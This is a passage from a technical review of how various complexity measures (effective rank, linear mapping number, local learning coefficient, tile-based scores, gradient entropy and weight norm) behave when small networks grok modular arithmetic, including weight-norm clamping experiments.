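Bakhtiarifard and colleagues provide a partial replication using a different estimate of complexity. They round each weight to one of 256 levels and write it as eight binary digits. Each digit position then gives a grid of zeros and ones, which they cut into 4 × 4 tiles. They look up each tile's complexity in a table based on simulations of small computing machines, where tiles that the machines print often count as simple. To get the estimate, they add up the tiles' complexities and compare the total with that of random weights.

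A network trained on arithmetic modulo 97 fitted the training pairs within a few epochs, and its validation loss reached zero after about 1,000. The complexity estimate stayed high during this delay and fell after the validation loss reached zero. This supports a fall in complexity after memorization but not a rise during memorization. Random starting weights have nearly the highest complexity on this scale, whereas the loss-based rule discards them, so the memorization peak depends partly on the choice of measure. The timing also differs from that in the runs of DeMoss and colleagues, where the size was already falling as the network generalized.

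Mehendale and Chopra examined the timing more closely in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. They tracked the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the hidden units in 29 runs that grokked. All 29 networks memorized their training pairs within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

Effective rank fell twice. The first fall came from weight decay, which shrank the random starting weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000. This alone lowered the effective rank to a plateau at about 60% of its initial value. It happened whether or not a network later grokked, so part of any early fall in compressed size may be unrelated to the circuit.

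The second fall followed generalization. In 28 of the 29 runs, it began after test accuracy first reached 10%. It was steepest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%, regardless of when that happened. From step 4,000 onwards, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked, but by only 15–23% in seven networks that had some weight decay and memorized without generalizing. The earlier study lacked this comparison, which strengthens the case that rank tracks the shift from memorization to generalization in transformers.

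Mehendale and Chopra then tested whether low rank makes networks grok earlier. They wrote a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, which limits its rank from the first step. Splitting a matrix this way changes training even without a rank limit, so they compared each rank-limited network with one whose matrix was split without a limit. The table gives the number of runs out of five that grokked and the mean step at which those runs grokked.

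| Largest rank allowed | Cap on the hidden layer's input matrix | Cap on the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, but split in two | 5 runs, step 14,100 | 5 runs, step 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 runs, step 14,350 | 1 run, step 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 runs, step 16,312 | 4 runs, step 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 runs, step 16,417 | none |
| 8 | 1 run, step 12,500 | none |

The finished circuit needs about 13 patterns in the hidden layer's input matrix and 8 in the embedding, so a cap of 16 leaves room for it. The caps still did not reliably make grokking happen earlier, and they often prevented it. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a signature of grokking and not its cause.

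They also show why the comparison network matters. In their plain network, splitting the first matrix without a cap made grokking seven to eight times faster. Adding a cap slowed the split network down, but would have looked helpful if the capped network had been compared with an ordinary one. DeMoss and colleagues have no such control for their regularizer, which changes several things at once.

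The rank caps show that low rank from the start is not enough to speed up grokking. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that a network may need many directions while it is learning the circuit and few once it has learned it. A later fall in rank could still help by removing what remains of the memorized table, and testing that requires preventing the fall.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports an experiment of this kind on the network's internal activity instead of its weights. The spectral entropy of that activity fell below the threshold the paper uses for its forecasts an average of 1,020 steps before generalization. Mixing the representations during training to prevent the drop delayed grokking by about 5,020 steps, and the effect was stronger in a further experiment that matched the weight norm. The mixing may also have disrupted the circuit directly,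 in which case the delay would not show that the drop in entropy matters. The activity and the weights can also simplify at different times, one early and the other late.

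## Other complexity measures and how far they agree

In the addition and subtraction runs of DeMoss and colleagues, compressed size fell clearly only when the compressor could exploit low rank. Measures that work on different principles can show whether the fall is specific to one compressor. Researchers have followed grokking runs with several such measures. Some count the pieces that make up a network's function, some test how freely its weights can move, and some score the patterns in its weights or gradients.

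### Counting linear pieces

In any region of the input space where the same ReLU units are active, a network's outputs are a linear function of its inputs. Counting these regions measures complexity, but only for ReLU networks. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, extended the idea to networks with smooth units and called the result the linear mapping number. They calculate it as follows:

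1. Take two inputs and 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
2. Run the network at each point and record its scores.
3. For each score, find r², the share of its variation that a straight line explains. The average over all scores is the pair's linear connectivity. It is 1 if every score changes in a straight line and 0 if every score traces a symmetric parabola.
4. Put the connectivities of all pairs into a square matrix, and divide the size of each eigenvalue by the total to get shares that add up to 1.
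5. Calculate the entropy of the shares in bits and raise 2 to that power.

Steps 4 and 5 apply the effective rank formula to a matrix of similarities between inputs instead of a matrix of weights. Suppose four inputs form two pairs, with full connectivity inside each pair and none between them. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, the two nonzero shares are one half each, and the linear mapping number is 2. It would be 1 if all four inputs were fully connected and 4 if none were. Two inputs with a connectivity of 0.5 give about 1.75, so the number need not be whole.

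A network without nonlinear units always has a linear mapping number of 1, but its weight norm can take any value. This is one reason Liu and colleagues prefer their measure to the weight norm.

The experiments used three-layer plain networks trained for 20,000 steps on 80% of the possible inputs. The tasks were addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and XOR of two five-digit binary numbers, where each output digit is 1 if the two input digits differ. An untrained network is close to linear, so its linear mapping number starts low. In the addition run, the network had memorized its training examples by step 200 and generalized by step 7,600. Its linear mapping number was higher after memorization than at the start, then fell steadily until the network generalized.

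During that fall, the number had a nearly linear relationship with the test loss, while the weight norm followed a complicated curve. This makes the number easier to interpret than the norm. It doesn't show that the number drives the test loss or the reverse, because both fell over the same few thousand steps, and any two steadily falling curves will correlate.

The result also depends on which layer one measures. Liu and colleagues count the mappings between the first hidden layer and the scores. In the addition network, the counts for the embedding and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization, with no sign of the coming change. An experimenter with a new network would have to try several layers to find the informative one.

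On XOR, the linear mapping number fell to about 15 as the network generalized, rose to about 20, and then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two correct solutions. For each digit, it can treat the input pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) as four separate cases, or treat (0,1) and (1,0) alike and need only three. Five digits then give 5 × 4 = 20 or 5 × 3 = 15. The match is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that the cases for different digits add up. If every combination of cases needed its own linear mapping, three cases per digit would give 3⁵ = 243. Liu and colleagues did not check their explanation against the weights. Test accuracy was already 100% during the rise to 20, so the linear mapping number can change even when generalization does not.

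### How freely the weights can move

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Consider the region around a solution where the loss stays within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The coefficient is the exponent λ, which is unrelated to the λ used for weight decay.

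| Loss near the solution | Size of the region with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√ε | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.2√ε | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free to vary | proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

A weight adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises quadratically as the weight moves away from its minimum, and adds nothing if it can vary freely without changing the loss. An ordinary model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2, and a network with many free directions has a smaller λ. The steepness of the valley doesn't affect λ, as the first two rows show.

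Singular learning theory connects the coefficient to generalization through Bayesian statistics. If two groups of solutions fit n training examples equally well and one has a coefficient lower by Δ, the theory predicts that the simpler group is about n^Δ times more probable when n is large. With 1,124 training pairs (40% of the table for p = 53), a difference of 1 makes it about 1,100 times more probable.

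This calculation compares solutions without reference to the number of training steps. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain that the coefficient indicates which solution the statistics favour, while the training process determines when, or whether, the network reaches it.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so researchers estimate the coefficient by random sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, the sampler takes many small steps. Each step combines the gradient of the training loss, random noise, and a pull back toward w*. The estimate is

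λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w*),

where β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise. If the loss holds a weight in place in the ordinary way, the noise raises nβ times the loss by about 1/2 on average. If the weight is free, the noise moves it without raising the loss.

The method uses only training data, but its estimates depend on its settings. Cullen and colleagues took 600 samples in each of three separate walks, kept the settings fixed across runs, and treated only relative changes as meaningful. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the coefficient for a small network that learned addition modulo 53, using settings chosen from a 5 × 5 grid of trials.

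*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests estimates of λ on linear networks, where the theoretical value is known. For a network whose 100 × 100 matrix has rank r, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed 87.3r − 0.43r² plus a constant, so they had the right shape but were about 13% too low.

### The coefficient during grokking

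Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. The units square their inputs, as in Gromov's construction, and the loss is squared error. Averaged over 100 seeds, the coefficient peaked while test accuracy was still low, then fell as accuracy rose. It kept falling after accuracy levelled off, then plateaued. The pattern also held for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

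On the same runs they estimated the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The trace and the coefficient rose and fell together until the end of the jump. Afterwards the coefficient kept falling while the trace began to rise.

The two measures can disagree because the trace adds up the curvature in every direction, while the coefficient of a quadratic loss is half the number of directions in which it curves. A loss of w₁² + w₂² has a trace of 4 and a coefficient of 1. A loss of 10w₁², which doesn't depend on w₂, has a trace of 20 and a coefficient of 1/2. Cullen and colleagues propose, but did not test, that something similar happens late in training, when weight decay reduces the number of directions that affect the loss while the remaining ones get steeper.

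They also derived formulas for the coefficient, but the formulas do not support the measured fall. For a network that memorizes with its first layer frozen at random weights, the coefficient lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, where K is the number of hidden units. For a typical network that has learned features in both layers, it is K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give between about 2,780 and 27,140 for the memorizing network and about 80,900 for the generalizing one, the reverse of the measured order. This is probably because the first formula counts only the output weights and the second counts both layers, so they are not comparable.

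The second formula gives a lower value if the trained network effectively uses fewer hidden units. A generalizing network that used 343 or fewer would score below the top of the memorizing range. But the final measured coefficient grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalized. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wider network does not simply contain the small network's solution plus unused units. So the coefficient reflects how a particular network computes the rule, not how complex the rule is.

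Lakkapragada found that the coefficient can also rank solutions in the wrong order. In a side experiment on predicting a sine-like curve, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower coefficient than a small wave-based model that generalized. The models had different architectures, and a wide network has many redundant weights whatever it has learned. Comparing the coefficient at different points in one network's training avoids this problem.

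Lakkapragada's main experiment tested whether the change in the coefficient predicts the delay. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the table modulo 53, 168 grokked. The hypothesis, borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, was that the logarithm of the delay is a linear function of a quantity that combines the loss and the coefficient before and after grokking. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction but explained little of the variation in the delay.

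### From free directions to bits

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects the local learning coefficient, λ, to description length. It proves that, if a network can represent the true pattern in the data, there is a code that describes the network and n examples together with a length about λ log n above the shortest possible average for the examples alone. The extra length describes the network, so a lower coefficient means a shorter description.

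An informal argument in the same paper connects the coefficient to rounding. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides the space of weights into cells of volume h^d. If a cell must be no larger than the region where the loss stays within ε, then h^d can be at most about ε^λ. Each weight therefore needs about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits, and the whole network needs λ log₂(1/ε). With ε = 1/1,024, an ordinary model (λ = d/2) needs 5 bits per weight. A network with a tenth of that coefficient needs half a bit per weight on average.

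The experiments used the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. For a large part of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98), though the fits excluded some checkpoints. The coefficient rose throughout training, so the experiments didn't test whether the two measures also fall together, as they would have to in a grokking run.

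We can expect them to differ there because the argument compares only volumes, and a cell can have the right volume and still not fit inside a long, thin region. Rounding works on one weight at a time, whereas the local learning coefficient doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the weights. In a low-rank matrix, the free directions usually involve many weights at once. That may be why rounding alone missed the fall in complexity in DeMoss and colleagues' addition runs, and the local learning coefficient might have detected it.

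### Looking for patterns in the weights

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* looks for regularity in the weights themselves. The network is a 48-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, far larger than the usual grokking network, trained on four arithmetic operations modulo 97. The method sorts the weights of each layer into four equal groups by size and replaces each weight with its group number. It then cuts the resulting grids into 4 × 4 tiles and looks up each tile's complexity in a table, as Bakhtiarifard and colleagues do. A tile b that occurs n_b times adds

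complexity(b) + log₂ n_b

to the total. A pattern that occurs 1,000 times therefore adds only about 10 bits more than one that occurs once.

The total stayed high and roughly flat while the network memorized, up to step 1,000. It dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalize, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then the weights showed visible bands and blocks. During the same interval, the embedding's frequency strengths became concentrated in a few waves. The paper does not measure which change came first.

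As with the other tile-based measure, the random starting weights already score so high that measured complexity doesn't rise during memorization. The linear mapping number is low for those weights and rises as the network memorizes.

Sorting into equal groups is meant to ensure that the fall doesn't simply reflect shrinking weights, and it does remove the effect of shrinking every weight by the same factor. But weight decay also erases the random starting values while the gradient maintains the weights the network uses, which changes the pattern of groups. Ruling this out as the cause of the fall would require the comparison with non-generalizing networks that Mehendale and Chopra made for effective rank.

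The paper also measured how much each attention head contributes to the answer by replacing its activity with its activity on a different sum. At step 1,000, influential heads were scattered over all 48 layers. By step 100,000, they were in the first 16 and last 16 layers, and skipping the heads in the middle 16 hardly changed accuracy. This evidence, which doesn't depend on how one encodes the weights, suggests that the network's computation became simpler.

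To explain the fall, the paper builds a simpler model with one adjustable number for each pair of frequencies, or p² in total. Memorizing uses nearly all of these numbers, while the rule for addition uses only p, so a rough estimate of the learning coefficient falls from p²/2 to p/2. For p = 97, that is from about 4,700 to about 49. The fall is built into the model, which has an explicit penalty for every non-zero number and deletes those below a threshold. The paper's account of the delay also requires the threshold to rise as the model processes more data, but its formula, √(2β ln n / n), gives a threshold that falls as n grows unless the penalty strength β increases.

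### Entropy of weights and gradients

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, track two scores that are much cheaper to compute. The absolute weight entropy, which they take from earlier work by Golechha, is

−Σ |w| ln |w|,

summed over the weights. The absolute gradient entropy is the same sum over the entries of the gradient, the direction in which the loss pushes the weights at one training step.

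Neither score is an entropy in the usual sense, because the weights or gradient entries do not add up to 1. The scores therefore depend on the size of the entries as well as their spread. A hundred entries of 0.1 score 23, and a hundred entries of 0.01 score 4.6, although both sets are equally spread out.

Zhou and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. The gradient entropy rose as training accuracy climbed to 100%, then fell as test accuracy climbed. This happened with ordinary training and with two methods that speed up grokking. One is their own, in which a small second network learns to reshape the gradients. Their method reached 95% test accuracy after 900 steps, compared with 1,650 for ordinary training, and its runs had lower entropy in both weights and gradients.

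They conclude that their method speeds up generalization by reducing the network's complexity, but their evidence doesn't rule out simpler explanations. If gradients shrank as the network finished learning, the score would fall even if the network stayed just as complex. Their method also rescales every gradient to a fixed length, and they found that this rescaling alone made ordinary training more stable. Gradient entropy is better regarded as a marker of the stages of training than as a measure of how much the network stores.

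### What the weight norm has to do with description length

Weight decay acts on the norm, and most of the measures above are meant to capture something closer to description length. A theorem connects the two. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited working memory, so they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the theorem is

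min ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the minimum is over all such networks that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. It is the squared norm that grows like K/log K. Musat proves a matching result for other norms.

The proof bounds the smallest norm from both sides:

- **The norm can't be much smaller.** Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size and adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so a network with squared norm Nδ² has at most N non-zero weights. One can write the network down by listing where those weights are, which takes about log₂ N bits each, and the values add a smaller amount. The result is a program for f of about N log₂ N bits, so K(f) can't be much larger than that.
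- **It needn't be much larger.** Musat takes the shortest program for f and stores it in a large grid of weights that are almost all zero. The positions of the non-zero weights encode the program, so n bits take only about n/log₂ n of them. A small circuit reads the program, and another part of the network runs it.

Applying the theorem loosely to the p = 113 example gives a required squared norm of about 1,770δ² for the 26,000 bits of training answers and about 36δ² for a 300-bit program for the rule. These figures ignore lower-order terms, which could be large at this scale because the theorem becomes exact only as K(f) goes to infinity.

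Musat states that the theorem covers only global optima and doesn't describe training. A trained network's norm may be far above the minimum for its function, so a large norm doesn't show that the function is complex. A small norm does imply a short program, but with ordinary weights the limit is very loose. For a network with a norm of 30 and weights stored to the nearest 0.01, the bound allows 30²/0.01², or 9 million, non-zero weights, about forty times as many as the transformer of Nanda and colleagues has in total.

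The theorem also doesn't cover the standard grokking network, because that network isn't looped and can't run arbitrary programs. It may need a larger norm for a short program than for a small table, which would fit the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fall in the norm during grokking is a fall in description length.

### Comparing the measures

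The table combines the measures in this section with those from earlier sections. "Jump" means the late rise in test accuracy, and "wait" means the time between memorization and the jump.

| Measure | Highest | Falls | Needs the answer in advance? | Disagreement on the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm (with weight decay) | Around memorization | Slowly during the wait, fastest around the jump | No | No second rise on XOR, unlike the linear mapping number |
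| Compressed size | Around memorization | As test accuracy rises | No | Rounding without the low-rank step showed no clear rise and fall on addition or subtraction |
| Effective rank (Mehendale and Chopra) | At the start | Partly during the wait, through decay alone; again after the jump | No | None reported |
| Linear mapping number | After memorization | Steadily during the wait | No, but the layer matters | Rose again on XOR when the weight norm did not |
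| Local learning coefficient | During the wait | As test accuracy rises, and afterwards | No, but the sampler needs tuning | Continued to fall after the jump while the Hessian trace rose |
| Tile-based complexity | From the start until memorization | During the same interval as the jump, or after it (Bakhtiarifard and colleagues) | No | None reported |
| Gradient entropy | Around the end of memorization | As test accuracy rises | No | None reported |
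| Restricted loss | Until the end of memorization | From the start of the wait | Yes, the key frequencies | Fell long before the frequencies in the weights became concentrated |

By all these measures, complexity is lower after grokking than just after memorization. The measures differ in when the fall begins, and the studies are too dissimilar to show which timing is right. Liu and colleagues used smooth units and cross-entropy, Cullen and colleagues used squared units and squared error, and the tile-based result comes from a network with 48 layers. Any of these differences could change the timing.

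Nobody appears to have tracked both the local learning coefficient and compressed size through the same grokking run, even though a theorem now connects the coefficient to description length. Nobody seems to have measured the linear mapping number alongside the local learning coefficient in a single run either, or gradient entropy alongside compressed size or rank.

Networks that memorize and never generalize are just as rare in these studies, except in Mehendale and Chopra's study of rank. The reported falls in the linear mapping number, the tile-based score and gradient entropy come from networks that went on to generalize. Lakkapragada calculated the learning coefficient before and after the jump only for the 168 networks that grokked, not for the 332 that did not.

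## What happens when the weight norm is held fixed or changed by hand

The weight norm is the easiest complexity measure to test as a cause of grokking because researchers can clamp it at any chosen value. If generalization requires the norm to fall, a network whose norm cannot fall should never grok.

### The moderate-norm account

The idea that a network generalizes only once its weights reach a particular norm goes back to *Omnigrok* (2022), in which Liu and colleagues trained networks at many fixed norms. They reset the norm after every step and recorded each network's final loss. The curve of training loss against norm was L-shaped, high at small norms and near zero at all larger ones. The test loss curve was U-shaped, high at both ends. Solutions that generalize therefore seemed to lie in a shell of moderate norm, the "Goldilocks zone".

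On this account, a network that starts at a larger norm quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training examples, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm to the zone. The wait should be inversely proportional to the strength of decay, as in the first-passage formula. Liu and colleagues found this relationship in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, over roughly a hundredfold range of decay strengths.

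Networks that learn modular addition start with an ordinary weight norm, which Liu and colleagues argue is too large after the embedding becomes orderly. While the embeddings of the numbers are still random, the later layers have to treat every pair of numbers as a separate case, which is 12,769 cases at p = 113. Once the embeddings are in order, the layers only have to tell apart the 225 possible sums, and a much smaller norm is enough.

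Omnigrok reports removing grokking in a transformer by controlling its weight norm. In the usual run, the norm rose during memorization and later fell below its starting value. When the starting weights were scaled to 0.8 times their normal size and the norm was held there, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The paper interprets this as placing the network, from the start, in the range of norms where it generalizes. But the network also learned the rule without any fall in its norm.

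Miller and colleagues treat the weight norm as a measure of description length and describe the Goldilocks zone as a region of low complexity. On this reading, complexity falls as the norm moves toward the zone, so an experiment that prevents this movement also tests their claim.

### One characteristic norm at grokking

Two studies from 2026 report that networks grok near one particular norm. Manir and Rupa recorded the norm in six networks, with one run each, and expressed it as the root-mean-square weight. Five networks of width 512 grokked between 0.0160 and 0.0254, with a mean of 0.0219. The sixth, of width 256, grokked at 0.0695. They conclude that a network's width sets a threshold norm, while other choices affect only how fast the network reaches it.

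Their main evidence is a pair of plain networks that grokked at nearly the same value, 0.0219 with ReLU units and 0.0225 with GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU). The delay was 180,000 steps with ReLU and 26,000 with GELU, a ratio of 6.9. But the GELU network had twice the weight decay. With equal weight decay, the GELU delay was 54,000 steps and the ratio was 3.3.

The shared norm may also be a coincidence of timing. In all six runs, the norm dropped quickly and leveled off at a low value, and the network grokked near the bottom of the drop. Once the norm has leveled off, it is about the same whenever the network groks, whether or not it contributed to grokking.

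Truong, Doan and colleagues (*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, 2026 preprint) found a tighter cluster of weight norms at grokking. They trained a plain network with 256 hidden units on addition modulo 59 and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. It stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the training set held 30% or 65% of the table. With weight decay at strength 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%.

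This characteristic norm depends on the strength of weight decay as well as on the task. It was about 49 at decay strength 3, 55 at strength 1 and 63 at strength 0.3, and it rose from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97. Truong and colleagues interpret it as the level toward which weight decay drives the norm. This interpretation doesn't settle whether the network had to reach that level to generalize.

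### Holding the norm with a clamp

They first trained networks freely and recorded the usual weight norm at grokking, which was 54.6 for p = 59. They then retrained from the same starting weights on the same 40% of pairs. After memorization, they clamped the norm by multiplying all the weight matrices by a common factor at every step to return it to ρ × 54.6. They tested four values of ρ and four learning rates, with 16 seeds for each combination and a limit of 30,000 steps.

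Clamping the weight norm cancels the direct effect of weight decay, because decay shrinks all the clamped matrices by the same factor and the clamp scales them back up. But the clamp fixes only the total norm, and the three weight matrices' shares of it drifted as much as they do in unclamped training, so the table could still shrink while the circuit grew. This is consistent with the circuit-efficiency account, because an efficient circuit also makes better use of a fixed norm.

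Networks grokked at all four norms. The table shows the median number of steps and an exponential curve through the results at ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15.

| ρ | Norm | Steps to grok, learning rate 0.001 | Exponential curve | Steps to grok, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | about 4,500 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
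| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | about 40,000 | 16,893 |

The curve has the form T = C·e^(αρ), where T is the time to grok and C is a constant. Its exponent is

α = ln(13,426 / 1,492) / (1.15 − 0.85) = 2.197 / 0.30 ≈ 7.3.

Every 0.10 added to ρ therefore roughly doubles the time to grok. The curve is close to the measured time at ρ = 1.00 but too high at 1.30, where it predicts 40,000 steps and the measured median was about 28,000. That median is slightly too low because a few of the 16 networks had not grokked when the runs ended. Truong and colleagues repeated this condition with a limit of 160,000 steps. All 12 networks grokked, and the median time was still only 0.71 of the time their exponential fit predicted.

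A finer sweep at ten values of ρ gave an exponent of 7.64, and the exponential fitted well for ρ from 0.85 to 1.25. The delay can look like a failure to generalize. At the standard learning rate, no network at ρ = 1.30 had grokked by step 20,000, and the group had earlier taken this to mean that a high norm prevents grokking. The same delay may partly explain the right arm of the U in *Omnigrok*, since a network that needs more steps than it gets ends with a high test loss.

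### Doubts about the top of the range

In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, a follow-up to the clamp study, Truong (2026) found that results at the highest norms depend on arithmetic precision. Truong repeated two conditions in 64-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 32-bit. At ρ = 1.15 the results agreed, with grokking after about 12,200 steps in 64-bit and 12,750 in 32-bit. At ρ = 1.25 the 32-bit networks grokked after about 25,400 steps, but the 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000.

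Truong attributes the difference to rounding errors that triggered a spurious early transition at ρ = 1.25. When the correct answer scores about 21 points higher than each of the 58 wrong ones, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. This happened on 31% of the training pairs at ρ = 1.25 and on none at 1.15, so Truong fits the exponential only up to 1.15.

This weakens two findings of the clamp study. The shortfall at ρ = 1.30 may be a rounding effect rather than a real flattening of the curve. The claim that networks grok at any fixed norm is well supported only up to about ρ = 1.15. Above that, 64-bit networks might grok much later than the exponential predicts, or not at all.

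The exponent may also be less universal than the clamp study claims. It was 7.9, 7.6, 7.4 and 7.1 for p = 41, 53, 59 and 71. Truong and colleagues attribute the decline to chance because the uncertainty ranges overlap, and they propose a shared value of about 7.5. But the follow-up's slope of 0.094 per unit of norm at p = 97, where the usual norm is 65.85, corresponds to an exponent of about 6.2, so the decline with p may be real.

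### Checking the clamp itself

The delay could come from something other than the level of the norm, and the two studies include several controls for this.

**One-time rescaling.** Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, then let training continue freely. The median time to grok varied by a factor of only 1.2, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Holding the norm at levels within the narrower range of 0.90 to 1.15 changed the time by a factor of 7.3. Similarly, in the group's first-passage study, cutting the weights by 10% once, at memorization, changed the median delay by only 80 steps over three seeds.

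Rescaling the weights thousands of times might disturb training regardless of the target norm. To test this, Truong trained networks to step 800, after they had memorized the training data, then copied each one and continued the copies in four ways. The table shows the median number of further steps they needed to grok at p = 59.

| Treatment from step 800 | Further steps to grok |
|---|---|
| Hold the norm at its current value divided by 1.15 | 1,525 |
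| Train freely | 4,225 |
| Hold the norm at its current value | 7,200 |
| Hold the norm at 1.15 times its current value | 24,162 |

The three clamped groups had their norms reset in the same way at every step and differed only in the target, so the level of the norm must account for the differences between them. The order of the groups was the same for all 12 seeds. In the second and third rows, networks started from the same state and grokked whether or not the norm could fall, but they grokked about 40% sooner when it could.

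Clamping the norm at a low value resembles strong weight decay, which also speeds up grokking. Truong and colleagues trained unclamped networks at decay strengths from 1 to 8 and plotted the time to grok against the norm at grokking. The clamped networks with ρ below 1 fell on the same curve, so stronger decay explains the speed-up. It cannot explain why clamping above the usual norm delays grokking, because stronger decay only lowers the norm.

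Truong and colleagues conclude from this comparison that no decay setting can reach the slow, high-norm states, but they left out decay strengths below 1. In their earlier measurements, unclamped networks at strength 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as networks clamped at ρ = 1.15. The clamp may therefore be reproducing what weak decay already does. They found this on sparse parity, where clamped networks fell on the weight-decay curve both above and below the usual norm.

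### Size of the scores

Clamping the weight norm also affects the scores, because larger weights in these networks produce larger scores. Truong separated the two effects with a temperature, a fixed number that divides all the scores before the loss is computed. The temperature is not a weight, so it can shrink the scores without changing the norm. Score size here means the square root of the sum of the squared scores, averaged over all pairs at the time of grokking.

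| ρ | Temperature | Score size | Steps to grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% more than tripled the time to grok, but dividing the scores by 1.7 at that higher norm removed the entire slowdown. To find how much of the effect runs through the scores, Truong estimated the time at ρ = 1.15 when the score size matches the original 23.9. Interpolating between the third and fourth rows gives about 5,200 steps. Restoring the score size therefore recovers

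(12,600 − 5,200) / (12,600 − 3,675) ≈ 83%

of the added time. The figure at p = 97 is 89%. The temperature hardly affected memorization, which took 175 to 200 steps at every setting for p = 59, so it did not simply speed up training in general.

Truong also combined four norms with three temperatures. Across these 12 settings, score size alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to grok, and the norm alone explained 41%. This regression is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment because score size was measured at the moment of grokking, so it partly depends on how long the network took to grok.

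Larger scores may slow a network down because the gradient on a training pair is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. If the correct answer leads 58 others by L points, that probability is about 58e^(−L), so each extra point cuts the gradient by a factor of 2.7. A delay that grows exponentially with the norm would be consistent with this, but Truong does not derive the law, and AdamW complicates the argument because it rescales small gradients.

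The size of the scores does not fully explain the delay. With squared error, which fixes how large the scores should be, raising the norm by 15% still slowed grokking by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and Truong does not identify the cause. In another experiment, Truong kept the total norm constant but moved part of it from the embedding to the output layer. This changed the time to grok by a factor of up to 2.2 at p = 59, so the total norm alone does not determine the delay, even at a fixed learning rate and decay strength.

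### Freezing the norm at memorization

The first-passage study by Truong and colleagues seems to show that the weight norm must fall for a network to grok. They froze the norm or switched off weight decay at memorization in six networks, and none grokked, while all three untouched networks did.

The norm was frozen at a very high value, though. It was about 109 at memorization, while the untouched networks grokked at about 48, so freezing corresponds to ρ ≈ 2.3. If the exponential law with an exponent of 7.5 held that far, the delay would be more than ten thousand times longer than usual. The law may well fail so far outside the tested range, but an ordinary run is too short to distinguish a network that never groks from one that needs tens of millions of steps. The result is consistent with the clamp experiments, but it doesn't show that grokking requires a falling norm.

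The study also measured how much the direction of the weights had changed since memorization. If all the weights are treated as a single arrow, the norm is its length, and the angle between two arrows shows how much the pattern of weights has changed. Shrinking every weight by the same factor does not change the angle. In these networks it also barely changes the top answer to each question, so a smaller norm cannot by itself turn a memorizing network into a generalizing one.

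The weights of the networks that grokked had turned by about 47 degrees when the networks generalized, compared with about 13 degrees for the frozen networks and about 10 for those without decay. A high norm slows this turning because an update of a given size changes the direction of a longer weight vector less. An update of size 1 at right angles to the weights turns them by about 1.2 degrees at a norm of 48 and by 0.5 degrees at 109.

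### The effective learning rate

This dependence of turning speed on the norm is the basis of a rival account. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, a study from Google DeepMind, argue that the effective learning rate is what matters. For optimizers like Adam, it is

learning rate / weight norm,

and for plain gradient descent the norm in the denominator is squared. The definition is exact when multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and it is an approximation for other networks.

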